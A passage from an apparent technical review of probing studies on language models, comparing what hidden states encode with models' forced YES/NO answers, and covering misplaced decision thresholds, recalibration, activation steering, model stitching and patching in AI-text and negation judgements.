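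Researchers should also train text-only classifiers on those labels, and measure the hidden states' contribution by how much the probe outperforms the best of these classifiers. Where words recur, a control task can show how much a probe can memorise. The study by Ashuach and colleagues suggests another baseline, a probe trained on the hidden states of a different model given the same text.

The test should also include types of items that were absent from training. Choo and colleagues held out five of the 25 subject areas in their scenarios, but all eight combinations of labels appeared in training. Because they trained a separate probe for each label, they could have left out one combination, such as requests that need all three capabilities, and tested the probes on it. Probes that had learned the three requirements separately should classify these requests correctly, but probes that had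 learned what typical requests look like might not.

An intervention is still needed to connect the probe with the model's behaviour. For example, in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) checked their probes against control tasks and then blocked attention to the instructions to see how the answers changed. For a query–probe gap, the most informative result would be that pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction corrected the prompted answers on new types of item, while equally large pushes in random directions did not.

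## Answers lost to a misplaced decision threshold

A simpler correction moves the cut-off between YES and NO without changing the activations. If that fixes a model's answers, its output already separated the valid items from the invalid ones, and a probe wasn't needed to find the difference. Villuri and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-0.6B, which had answered YES to all 1,200 of their logic questions, and measured how much of the query–probe gap was left.

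### Checking a conclusion against its premises

The questions come from a dataset that Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, had built to study how hidden states change over the course of an argument. GPT-5 wrote 30 abstract proofs of 8 to 16 steps and then rewrote each one for 20 topics. In the weather version of one proof, the premises are roughly these:

- Converging moisture over the city produces thunderclouds.
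- Thunderclouds bring heavy rain.
- Temperatures fall wherever a cold front passes.
- Moisture is converging over the city.
- A cold front is passing the airport.

So the city will get heavy rain and the airport will get colder. The finance version has the same structure but is about a bank loan and a bond.

Villuri and colleagues showed the model the premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to say in one word whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 items had the true conclusion, and the rest had a false one that differed from it by a single change. A language model wrote these false conclusions, which were then checked. In 527 of the 600, the change reversed a statement, for example by adding "not". In 46 it replaced one thing with another from the premises, and in 27 it swapped parts between the two halves of the sentence. Fixed rules, such as changing "some" to "all",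 produced a further 503 false conclusions without a language model.

A linear probe was trained on the items from 29 proofs and tested on the remaining proof, and this was repeated until every proof had served as the test. The layer was chosen using only the training proofs. The probe therefore could not succeed by recognising a proof whose answers it had already seen.

The model also answered YES to all 503 rule-made conclusions, and changing the order of the two options made no difference. When the researchers reversed the question, so that NO became the right answer for valid conclusions, accuracy fell to 38%. The model still mostly answered YES. Its answers depended slightly on validity, but in the wrong direction, since 32 of its 40 NO answers were for invalid conclusions, where YES was now correct. These counts fit a test on about 200 items.

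The probe reached an AUC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8%. A score for how many words the conclusion shared with the premises had an AUC of 0.759.

Some false conclusions sound odd even without the premises, and a probe can detect this. A probe on hidden states had an AUC of 0.817 with the conclusion alone, 0.828 with premises from a different argument, and 0.962 with the right premises. The premises mattered most for false conclusions that swapped who did what using the same words, where the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. For simple negations, the AUC was 0.933 with the conclusion alone. The probe therefore did detect whether a conclusion followed from the premises, but much of its overall score came from plausibility. Villuri and colleagues report this check only for probes, so plausibility may have helped the model's logit margins too.

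### A good ranking on the wrong side of zero

A forced answer depends only on the sign of the logit margin m. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of m over all items. The *offset* μ/σ measures how far the average margin is from zero, where the answer changes, in standard deviations. For Qwen3-0.6B the offset was 4.6, and all 1,200 margins were above zero.

A simple model shows how much an offset of this size can hide. Suppose that the margins for valid and invalid conclusions follow two normal curves of equal width s, with means d × s apart. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

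AUC = Φ(d / √2)

best accuracy with one cut-off = Φ(d / 2).

The measured AUC of 0.887 gives d ≈ 1.7, which means an accuracy of about 80% at the best threshold. But with an offset of 4.6, even the average invalid conclusion has a margin about five widths above zero, so the model would almost never answer NO and its accuracy would be 50%.

### Three explanations for chance-level answers

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three situations in which a model's answers carry no information, and separate them by measuring the margin and the probe.

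| Situation | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What could repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High | High | A new cut-off |
| Misalignment | About 0.5 | High | Access to the hidden states |
| Absence | Low | Low | Neither |

Misalignment gives the strongest support for claiming that a model has hidden knowledge. The hidden states distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but the output layer projects them onto a direction that doesn't separate the two. Absence means only that a linear probe finds no information beyond what is in the margin. The information could still be present in a nonlinear form.

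Real models can fall between these categories. Qwen3-0.6B was mainly miscalibrated, but the probe's AUC was 0.076 higher than the margin's (95% interval 0.057 to 0.096), which Villuri and colleagues attribute to misalignment. They also found that the output direction separated the two kinds of conclusion 75% as well as the probe's direction did. The 0.076 difference may overestimate the misalignment, since the probe was trained on more than a thousand labelled items and the margin on none.

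### Repairing the answers

Villuri and colleagues moved the cut-off by fitting a single number τ to the margins from 29 proofs, then answering YES on the remaining proof only when m was above τ. The fitted value was 2.93, which means answering YES only when its rescaled probability is above about 95%.

| Method, Qwen3-0.6B | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 50.0 |
| Cut-off estimated from an input without content | 55.9 |
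| Cut-off at the median margin | 81.0 |
| Fitted cut-off | 81.0 |
| Four worked examples in the prompt | 81.4 |
| Written reasoning, up to 2,048 tokens | 90.2 |
| Probe | 89.8 |

The fitted cut-off gets about as much accuracy as the AUC allows. It doesn't require hidden states or even the exact margins. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) points out that some commercial interfaces let users add a constant to a token's logit, which has the same effect as moving the cut-off. Here, a user could subtract 2.93 from the logit for YES.

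The worked examples mostly corrected the threshold. Villuri and colleagues measured the margins of the same 1,120 items with and without four examples. With the examples, the offset fell from 4.64 to 0.01, while the AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.79, so the examples reordered some items without improving the ranking much. A large gain from a few examples therefore doesn't show that a model has learned the task from them.

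Reasoning must have changed something other than the cut-off, because no cut-off on the original margins could have reached 90%. The obvious explanation is that the model worked through more of the proof, though Villuri and colleagues leave the question open.

A cut-off fitted to one wording of the question is less useful for another. Accuracy was 77% to 83% when the two wordings had similar offsets, but only 63% to 75% when the offsets differed by two standard deviations.

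### Earlier work on label bias

Researchers had corrected misplaced thresholds before. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a few labelled examples and asked it to classify new texts. With one prompt for film reviews, the model gave "Positive" a high probability far too often. Raising the cut-off for answering "Positive" from 50% to 68% would have made the model 94% accurate. Reversing the order of two examples also changed the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 from 88.5% to 51.3%.

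They traced the bias to GPT-3's tendency to choose answers that were frequent in the prompt, answers near the end of the prompt, and words that are common in ordinary text. On a set with equal numbers of items from 14 topics, it predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

Their correction requires no labels. They replaced the text to be classified with something empty, such as "N/A", and checked which answer the model preferred. In one prompt it gave "Positive" 61.8%, although "N/A" is neither positive nor negative. They then divided each answer's probability by the probability it had for the empty input. For two answers, this amounts to subtracting one margin from another:

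m′ = m − m(N/A).

In this example the cut-off moves from zero to ln(0.618 / 0.382), or about 0.48. The method raised accuracy by up to 30 points, with the largest GPT-3 going from 43.9% to 73.9% at sorting news stories by topic with no examples in the prompt. These models are several years old, but the problem remains. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) extends this kind of correction to answers of several tokens.

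On the logic questions, the same correction brought Qwen3-0.6B to only 55.9%. The estimated offset varied by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder, so an empty input was a poor guide to how the model treats a real argument. The median margin worked better because it comes from real items. Burns and colleagues had used the same idea for their balanced query.

The median is a good cut-off only if about half of the correct answers are YES. If 90% of the conclusions were valid, the median would still assign NO to half of all the conclusions, so at least 40% of the answers would be wrong.

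### Other prompts and answer words

To check whether the misplaced threshold was specific to one prompt, Villuri and colleagues tested five models from three families with three wordings, four pairs of answer words and both orders of the options, for a total of 120 combinations of model and prompt. In the 90 combinations whose answer words had a relevant meaning, such as YES and NO, accuracy fell steadily as the size of the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93) and was at chance beyond about two standard deviations.

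Part of this is true by definition, because a large enough offset always produces the same answer. The more informative result is that the ranking stayed fairly stable while accuracy changed, so much of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from a shifting threshold. Within each model, the AUC of the margin varied two to eight times less than accuracy did. Correcting the threshold for each prompt reduced the standard deviation of Qwen3-4B's accuracy across prompts from 10.7 points to 2.2.

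The other 30 combinations used arbitrary letters, with "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't. With one order of the options, the AUC of Qwen3-4B's margin was 0.03. The model separated the two kinds of conclusion almost perfectly but reversed the letters. Moving the threshold can't correct this reversal, and accuracy stayed at about 50%. Swapping the two letters would raise the AUC to 0.97, but recognizing the need to swap them requires labels. A misplaced threshold also can't explain below-chance rankings such as those in *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), where some models rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

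### Larger models

The threshold problem had disappeared in the two larger Qwen3 models that Villuri and colleagues examined most closely.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer, accuracy (%) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Forced choice between YES and NO, accuracy (%) | 50.0 | 92.3 | 94.3 |
| Fitted cut-off, accuracy (%) | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |
| Margin, AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
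| Probe, AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

When free to write anything, the 8B model did worse than the 4B model because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Of the other replies, 93.7% were correct. Restricting the model to those two words, with the ordinary cut-off at zero, raises its accuracy from 84.8% to 94.3%. Villuri and colleagues report 94.2% with a fitted cut-off and present the increase as a gain from calibrated decoding, but the gain comes from the restriction, and the fitted cut-off adds nothing.

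The probe's lead over the margin was only 0.010 at 4B and 0.008 at 8B, and the intervals barely excluded zero. Of the 82 items that the 4B model got wrong, a probe classified about 52 (63%) correctly. But its overall accuracy was only 1.8 points higher than the model's (95.0% against 93.2%), so it must also have been wrong on about 30 items that the model got right. Liu and colleagues found a similar mixture of corrections and new errors in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

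The 0.6B model's offset doesn't seem to come from training the model as an assistant, because the base version already had an offset of 2.6 and answered YES to nearly everything. The base version of the 4B model had an offset of −0.2 and was 91.4% accurate.

### The maze

In the logic task, part of the signal came from how plausible a conclusion sounded. The maze task, with the ant on a grid, removes this clue because the proposed position alone doesn't indicate whether it is correct.

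Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so there was almost nothing for either method to recover. Villuri and colleagues count this as absence. The result is useful for their method because a probe with enough labels might be expected to detect some pattern, but this one detected very little in 1,600 items.

On paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. Villuri and colleagues describe this as a small version of the logic result, but the margin achieved less than half of the probe's advantage over chance (0.087 of 0.204), compared with most of it in the logic task (0.387 of 0.464). By their measure, misalignment was the larger problem on short paths. The claim that most hidden knowledge is already in the output logits may therefore hold for tasks that a model does well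 internally, but less so for tasks it can only partly do.

### When the model writes its own conclusion

The text-only classifier that matched or beat hidden-state probes comes from a separate experiment, in which Villuri and colleagues had the models write the conclusions themselves, as most earlier studies of hidden knowledge did. The classifier's ten features included the length, format and completeness of the answer.

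The result depended on how the answers were marked. When the researchers marked them by matching keywords, the visible features had an AUC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. When two strong language models marked them, the visible features were clearly better for the 4B model, with an AUC of 0.947 against 0.818 under the strict standard. Most of the failed answers were fragments or half of a conclusion, which is easy to see from the text.

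Keyword matching was also a problem because whether an answer contains certain words depends partly on its form, and any hidden state that records the form will predict it. A probe can then seem to detect correctness when it is only predicting whether the keywords appear. The stricter marking reduced the share of conclusions marked correct from 15.7% to 5.5%. With so few correct examples, a probe with many weights may have been at a disadvantage against a classifier with ten features, so the experiment doesn't show that the hidden states contained no information beyond those features.

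Studies of other tasks give mixed results. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, output probabilities and features of the question together predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did (AUCs of 0.681 and 0.683), and adding the hidden states to them raised the score by about 0.05. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.881 for predicting whether a program will pass its tests, against 0.657 for prompt length alone, though a fuller set of features might have come closer to the probe. Kazei suggests expecting little from such probes in general, because correctness depends partly on the world and the model need not represent it at all. A decision to refuse, however, must appear somewhere in the hidden states because the model computes it.

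### Gaps that a new cut-off doesn't close

A misplaced threshold can't explain some gaps, including the one that Gekhman and colleagues measured by ranking answers to the same question, because ranking doesn't use a threshold. In the study of spoken emphasis, recalibration hardly helped.

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) explain such gaps by the geometry of the hidden states. They trained two linear probes on the same hidden state, a *knowledge probe* to predict the correct option and a *prediction probe* to predict the option the model will choose. Each probe's weight vectors span a small subspace, and the average angle between the two subspaces was 60 to 80 degrees in the middle layers and nearly 90 degrees in the later ones.

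Their method, KAPPA, changes the hidden state so that the prediction probe's scores match the knowledge probe's. With one score per probe, and leaving out the biases, the smallest change that achieves this is

h′ = h + (k − p) w / (w · w),

where k is the knowledge score, p the prediction score and w the prediction probe's weight vector. Taking the product with w shows that the new prediction score is k. A fitted cut-off shifts every item by the same amount, but here the shift k − p differs from question to question. In practice, Park and colleagues also multiplied the knowledge scores by 10 or 30 to make the push stronger.

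The table gives accuracy in percent, with KAPPA applied to six layers. BBQ-Age tests for stereotypes about age, and GSM8k contains school maths problems, each given here with four answer options.

| Model | Test | Model's answers | With KAPPA | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BBQ-Age | 59.9 | 76.8 | 89.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8k | 32.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
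| Qwen 2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | 58.8 | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | BBQ-Age | 83.2 | 85.5 | 92.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GSM8k | 47.8 | 49.2 | 50.3 |

The probe and the model scored almost the same on tests of factual knowledge, such as science questions from MMLU.

A preference for one answer letter is unlikely to explain the large gaps. Park and colleagues tried 32 prompt formats for each test, kept the one with the most balanced answers, and presented each question with its options in several orders. At the layers where they intervened, the prediction probe's directions were also 65 to 70 degrees from the output vectors for the answer symbols, so KAPPA doesn't simply raise one symbol's logit.

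A model can also favour or avoid an option because of its content. "Undetermined" is the right answer to about half of the BBQ questions, but Llama chose it only 13% to 27% of the time, while the knowledge probe chose it 38% to 51% of the time. Since the option's position changes, an offset for a letter would not correct this. An offset for the word "undetermined" might, and it would show how much of the gap is due to miscalibration. The knowledge probe had thousands of labelled examples from which it could learn that this option is often right.

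### Beyond 8 billion parameters

Villuri and colleagues, who used synthetic tasks in English and models of up to 8 billion parameters, suggest that the offset disappears as models get larger. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give reason to doubt this. They tested 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on whether it is wise to use a tool in a given situation. For example, using a humidifier is a good idea in a very dry room but not in a dangerously wet one.

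A fixed rule gives each question a score e from −3 to 3 for how much the tool would help, and YES is right when e is above zero. Dong and colleagues then fitted each model's answers with

P(YES) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(e − c))).

The slope a is the model's *sensitivity*, which is how closely its answers follow the evidence. The *criterion* c is the score at which YES and NO are equally likely.

Sensitivity generally rose with model size within a family. The criterion moved towards zero in some families, partly because of the higher sensitivity, but it had no clear relation to size across all the models. Two releases of Mistral-Small with 24 billion parameters had criteria of 2.18 and −1.10, so the first answered YES too rarely and the second too often. Of the 21 models with a reliable estimate, 18 were biased towards NO, whereas Qwen3-0.6B was biased towards YES on the logic questions. *Benchmarking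 LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also found that some models were strongly biased towards YES and others towards NO.

Villuri and colleagues moved the cut-off only at the output. Dong and colleagues also moved it inside the model, by adding a direction to the activations and then training four models to imitate their own altered versions. This shifted the cut-off without significantly changing sensitivity, while a random direction of the same length did not shift it. Accuracy rose in models that had been too reluctant to act and fell in those that had been too ready to act.

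## How instructions and post-training change the answer

The wording of a prompt can change an answer in other ways than by shifting the cut-off. A prompt that asks for a judgement contains a text and an instruction for judging it. The instruction could affect how the model represents the text, or how it then uses that representation. Post-training, which turns a pre-trained model into an assistant, could also affect either of these.

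### Reading the text and producing the answer

Waldis and colleagues tested this by training linear probes on the hidden states of the text and on those of the answer. They used five yes–no tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Task | What the model judges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Grammar | "The patients care for Adam" or "The patient care for Adam" |
| StereoSet | Whether a text contains a stereotype | A "strong" or a "weak" mover carries a couch |
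| oLMpics | Whether a text is coherent | "It was not manly" or "It was really manly", then "it was really unmanly" |
| EWOK | Knowledge of the world | Someone 35 years older than Wei is Wei's "parent" or "child" |
| ToM | Whether the last sentence fits the story | The banana is in the basket where Carter put it, or in a cupboard |

One prompt put the instruction before the text, another put it after the text, and a third replaced it with four labelled examples. In a decoder-only model, an instruction that comes after the text can't influence the text's hidden states. If putting the instruction first changed how a model represents the text, the probes on the text should do better or worse with the instruction-first prompt.

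The text probes' accuracy varied by at most 0.7 percentage points across the three prompts, compared with 2.2 points for the answer probes. The answer probes' scores also tended to rise with the accuracy of the models' own answers (a rank correlation of 0.62), while the text probes' scores did not (−0.15).

The correlation of 0.62 is less impressive than it looks, because Waldis and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the output tokens, which seem to include the answer word itself. If so, a probe can detect whether the model has just written "yes" or "no", and its score will follow the model's accuracy almost automatically. This would also explain why these probes agreed with the model's answers most often in the earliest layers, where a hidden state is still close to the starting vector for its word. Text information still has some bearing on the answers, since within each task the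 text probes' predictions for individual items correlated weakly with the model's answers, from 0.15 for ToM to 0.37 for BLiMP.

### Hiding the instruction

Waldis and colleagues then blocked attention to the instruction in two ways. Blocking it only from the text lowered the models' accuracy by 4.0 points and the text probes' accuracy by 0.8. Blocking it from everything after the instruction lowered the models' accuracy by 58.0 points, but the answer probes' accuracy by only 3.0.

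The 58-point drop mostly reflects a change in how the models answered, not in their judgement. The models had scored about 66% with this prompt, so they must have ended up near 8%, far below the 50% that random answers would give. They had evidently stopped writing a plain "yes" or "no", since they could not attend to any request for one. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat the drop as an upper limit.

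The 4-point drop is more informative, but it averages opposite effects. Hiding the instruction from the text lowered accuracy by 13 points on grammar and raised it by 6 on the ToM stories, with little change on oLMpics and EWOK. Reading a sentence with the instruction in view therefore seems to help with grammar. Waldis and colleagues describe this as a closer link between reading and answering in tasks that depend on the form of a sentence.

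Scale and instruction tuning affected the answer probes more than the text probes. From the smallest to the largest Qwen 2.5 model (0.5 to 32 billion parameters), the information that probes found rose by 46% in the answer and 30% in the text. For OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, it rose by 30% and 20%. Instruction-tuned models had almost the same text scores as their base versions but clearly higher answer scores, especially on knowledge and reasoning. Here too, better answers alone would raise the scores of a probe that can read the answer word. The stable text scores are better evidence that instruction tuning leaves how models read the text mostly unchanged.

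### Task signals shared by instructions and examples

Instructions and worked examples can lead to very different accuracy on the same questions. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B for the opposites of a set of words, and accuracy differed by up to a factor of four between prompts. They looked for an explanation in the model's attention heads, the parallel units of each layer's attention mechanism.

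Yang and colleagues multiplied each head's output by the vocabulary's output vectors, as the model does with its final hidden state, and looked at the highest-scoring words. For some heads, which they called *lexical task heads*, these words described the task. One head in layer 16 gave "cities" and "towns" both for the instruction "The capital city of Japan is" and for the examples "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". The examples don't contain the word "city", so the head can't simply have copied it from them. On average over 17 simple tasks, 73% of the lexical task heads were the same for instructions and for examples. The definition is loose, since a head qualifies if one of its top ten words describes the task in at least a tenth of the prompts.

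The heads also affect the answers. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts for a task and inserted the averages into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Accuracy rose whether the averages came from instructions or from examples. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. The task signal seems to steer other heads, which retrieve facts about Japan, towards the fact the task requires.

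Failed prompts activated fewer of these heads, and activated them less strongly. Amplifying the heads fixed some failures. In other cases, the prompt activated a competing task. After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of the manufacturer, Dodge, because North Korea is both the missile's producer and its country.

A query can therefore fail because the prompt doesn't activate the task strongly enough, even when the model could retrieve the answer. A probe doesn't depend on this signal in the same way because its training labels define the task. But the heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task, and all 17 tasks can be described in a word or two, whereas judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences has no obvious short label.

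### Sensitivity and criterion

Laubrock studied how post-training affects models' judgements of whether a person or an AI wrote a text, using texts whose origin was known. The German texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 passages from newspaper articles and 238 textbook summaries. Recognising AI text is hard even for much stronger models. In a pilot test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the AI chat messages, labelled at most 14% of their own messages as AI-written.

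In the main study, Laubrock compared six open base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions, using the same plain prompt for both. Each text's score was log P("KI") − log P("Mensch") (German for "AI" and "human"), averaged over both orders of the options.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human judgements, separates two properties of such scores. *Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how well the scores separate AI texts from human ones:

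d′ = √2 · z(AUC).

Here z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and d′ is the distance between two normal curves from the previous section, calculated from the AUC. An AUC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, an AUC of 0.76 gives 1, and an AUC of 0.24 gives −1.

The *criterion*, c, measures the preference for one answer. If H is the share of AI texts that a model attributes to an AI, and F the share of human texts that it attributes to an AI, then

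c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

It is zero when the two kinds of mistake are equally common, and positive when the model answers "human" too readily. Dong and colleagues used the same word for a cut-off on their scale of evidence, so the two studies' numbers aren't comparable.

### Texts in the wrong order

The table gives d′ for the answers before and after post-training. The last row gives the median for linear probes on the hidden states at the end of the prompt.

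| Model | Chat messages | Newspaper | Textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |
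| Probes | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |

Sensitivity fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons. The average change over the six model families was −0.34 (95% interval −0.56 to −0.11). With two more prompt wordings included, the average was −0.29, but sensitivity fell with all three wordings in only 8 of the 18 comparisons. Sensitivity therefore tends to fall on average, but not reliably in every model.

The probes did far better than the answers, but classifiers that only counted words, without using a language model, matched or beat the probes on all three kinds of text.

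Many of the answers have a d′ below zero. After post-training, Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on newspaper passages, which means that when an AI text is paired with a human text, the human text gets the higher score for "AI" about three-quarters of the time. A misplaced threshold can't cause this, because moving the threshold doesn't reorder the texts. If the scores follow two normal curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between them would still classify only about 31% of these passages correctly, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer, since each set is balanced.

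A model that puts texts in the wrong order could be applying one fixed idea of what AI text looks like, rather than representing authorship correctly and then reversing it. Such an idea would be right about some texts and wrong about others, because the signs of AI writing differ between kinds of text. When Laubrock applied probes trained on newspaper passages to the chat messages in the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, the probes also put the messages in the wrong order. After post-training, most of the models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of an AI. In the chats, students had used more long words and adjectives than the AI systems, which were imitating informal messages.

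Putting 16 labelled texts in the prompt corrected part of the problem. Sensitivity (d′) rose reliably in 8 of 11 tests on chats and 4 of 6 on textbooks, but post-trained models remained less sensitive than their base versions.

Post-training also changed how models used information about the mix of texts. Some prompts stated that 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. If a model's scores are log odds, and it combines this information with the evidence as probability theory requires, the change should raise every score by

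ln(0.8 / 0.2) − ln(0.2 / 0.8) = 2.77.

The base models' scores rose by only 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, the scores of five of the six models rose by 3.67 to 10.93. Generally larger scores explain part of the increase, but in the original units these models now responded too strongly to the stated share.

### Combining layers from two models

Laubrock used *model stitching* to find where in the network the change occurs, working with Apertus and OLMo 2 because their developers had released the intermediate versions. In both models, sensitivity on the textbook summaries fell during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations.

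1. Take the first few layers from the base model and the remaining layers from the SFT model.
2. Pass the hidden states from one part to the other unchanged. This is possible because both models started from the same pre-trained weights.
3. Run the texts through the hybrid and measure d′.
4. Repeat with a different number of layers, and with the two models' roles reversed.

If training had changed only the last steps before the answer, the upper layers should determine the result. For the textbook summaries, the lower layers mattered more:

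| Combination | Apertus | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| SFT model | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Lower layers from base, upper layers from SFT | 0.59 (first 8 layers) | −0.01 (first 16) |
| Lower layers from SFT, upper layers from base | −0.50 (first 8 layers) | −0.48 (first 6) |

Both networks have 32 layers, and replacing the bottom eight layers of the Apertus base model with SFT layers was enough to remove its advantage. But the hybrid's d′ of −0.50 is well below that of either original model, so the combination had an effect of its own. On the chats, early base layers undid most or all of the effect of SFT, but early SFT layers alone didn't produce it. Stitching shows which weights can transfer a difference to another network, but it doesn't show exactly where the network computes that difference.

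### Exchanging hidden states at selected positions

Stitching exchanges everything at a given layer, while *activation patching* can exchange only the hidden states of the text or only those of the question after it.

1. Run one model, the donor, on a prompt and save its hidden states after a chosen layer.
2. Run the other model, the recipient, on the same prompt. At that layer, replace its hidden states at the selected positions with the donor's.
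3. Let the recipient's remaining layers finish the computation, and measure d′.
4. Calculate the share of the difference between the two models that the patch transferred:

share = (d′ patched − d′ recipient) / (d′ donor − d′ recipient).

At layer 16, inserting the base model's states for the text into the Apertus SFT model left d′ near zero (−0.04 before, −0.11 after). Inserting the base model's states for the question and answer cue that follow the text raised d′ to 0.41, almost the base model's own 0.43. The reverse exchange removed the base model's sensitivity. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

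This result doesn't rule out an earlier change in how the model reads the text, because by layer 16 the positions after the text already contain information from it. Laubrock repeated the exchange at other layers. In Apertus, the text states from layers 2 to 12 accounted for 22% to 46% of the difference when inserted into the base model. In OLMo 2, they accounted for none of it at any layer. From layer 14 upwards, the difference was in the states after the text in both models.

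Probe results support this picture. Probes trained on the text states of one version worked almost as well on the other, with an average loss of at most 0.15 in d′. But at the last position of the prompt, the average loss in the upper third of the network was between 0.7 and 1.9. Many text probes had near-perfect scores, however, which leaves little room to detect a change.

### What post-training changed about "not"

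Post-training can also improve a model's judgement. Laubrock gave the same models negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" and asked whether they were true. The maximum d′ in this test is 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
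| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Four base models answered poorly even though a probe perfectly separated the true statements from the false ones. After post-training, all four answered well. The scores of the two Gemma base models are less certain because these models put little probability on either permitted answer. Laubrock concludes that the base models already represented whether these statements were true and that post-training taught them to use this information.

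The probe results don't quite establish this. Every statement in the set contains "not", so a statement is true exactly when the city and country don't match. A probe can get every item right by detecting whether they match and learning from its labels that a match means "false". It doesn't need a hidden state that combines the fact with the negation.

A second test suggests that the base models may have lacked this combination, at least in the form they used for simple statements. Laubrock trained a probe on statements without negation and applied it to negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probe tended to score false statements above true ones, with a d′ of −1.28 and −1.43, as expected if it had learned to detect matching places. After SFT, a probe trained the same way reached 0.69 and 3.05. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from a new way of representing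 negation, not just better use of an existing one. Training and testing one probe on a mixture of negated and ordinary statements would help decide between these explanations.

The patching results support the same conclusion for OLMo 2. Inserting the SFT model's states for the statement into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the repair, so the base model's upper layers could already use the improved representation. The result was similar when the statement came before the question, so it doesn't depend on the model processing the question first. In Apertus, inserting the states for the statement transferred at most 23% of the repair, while inserting the states after the statement transferred 96% at layer 10.

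For ordinary statements on diverse facts, post-training changed the answers much less. It raised the d′ of OLMo 2's answers from 1.79 to 1.84. A probe on the base model reached 2.15, so there was little unused information to recover.

### Two thousand labelled judgements

The SFT data may explain why post-training helped with negation and hurt with authorship. The data for OLMo 2 contained 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but Laubrock found none to judge whether an AI had written a text. To test the effect of authorship examples, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 of the original SFT conversations, with or without about 2,000 authorship judgements of German news articles. The table gives d′.

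| Test material | Conversations only | With correct labels | With random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New articles of the same kind | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper passages | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Correct labels greatly improved the answers on three kinds of text but made them worse than chance on the chats. Practice with an unrelated yes–no question about the same articles had almost no effect on the three original sets of texts, so familiarity with the format alone doesn't explain the improvement.

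The failure on the chats suggests that the labels taught the model to answer from features it already represented, including on texts where those features were misleading. Laubrock trained a probe on the base model's representations to recognise AI-written news, then applied it to the chats. The probe put them in the wrong order. Its scores for individual messages predicted the answers of the models trained on correct labels (a rank correlation of 0.68) better than word-counting classifiers trained on the same news did (0.32). The probe's scores did not predict the answers of the models trained on random labels (0.04).

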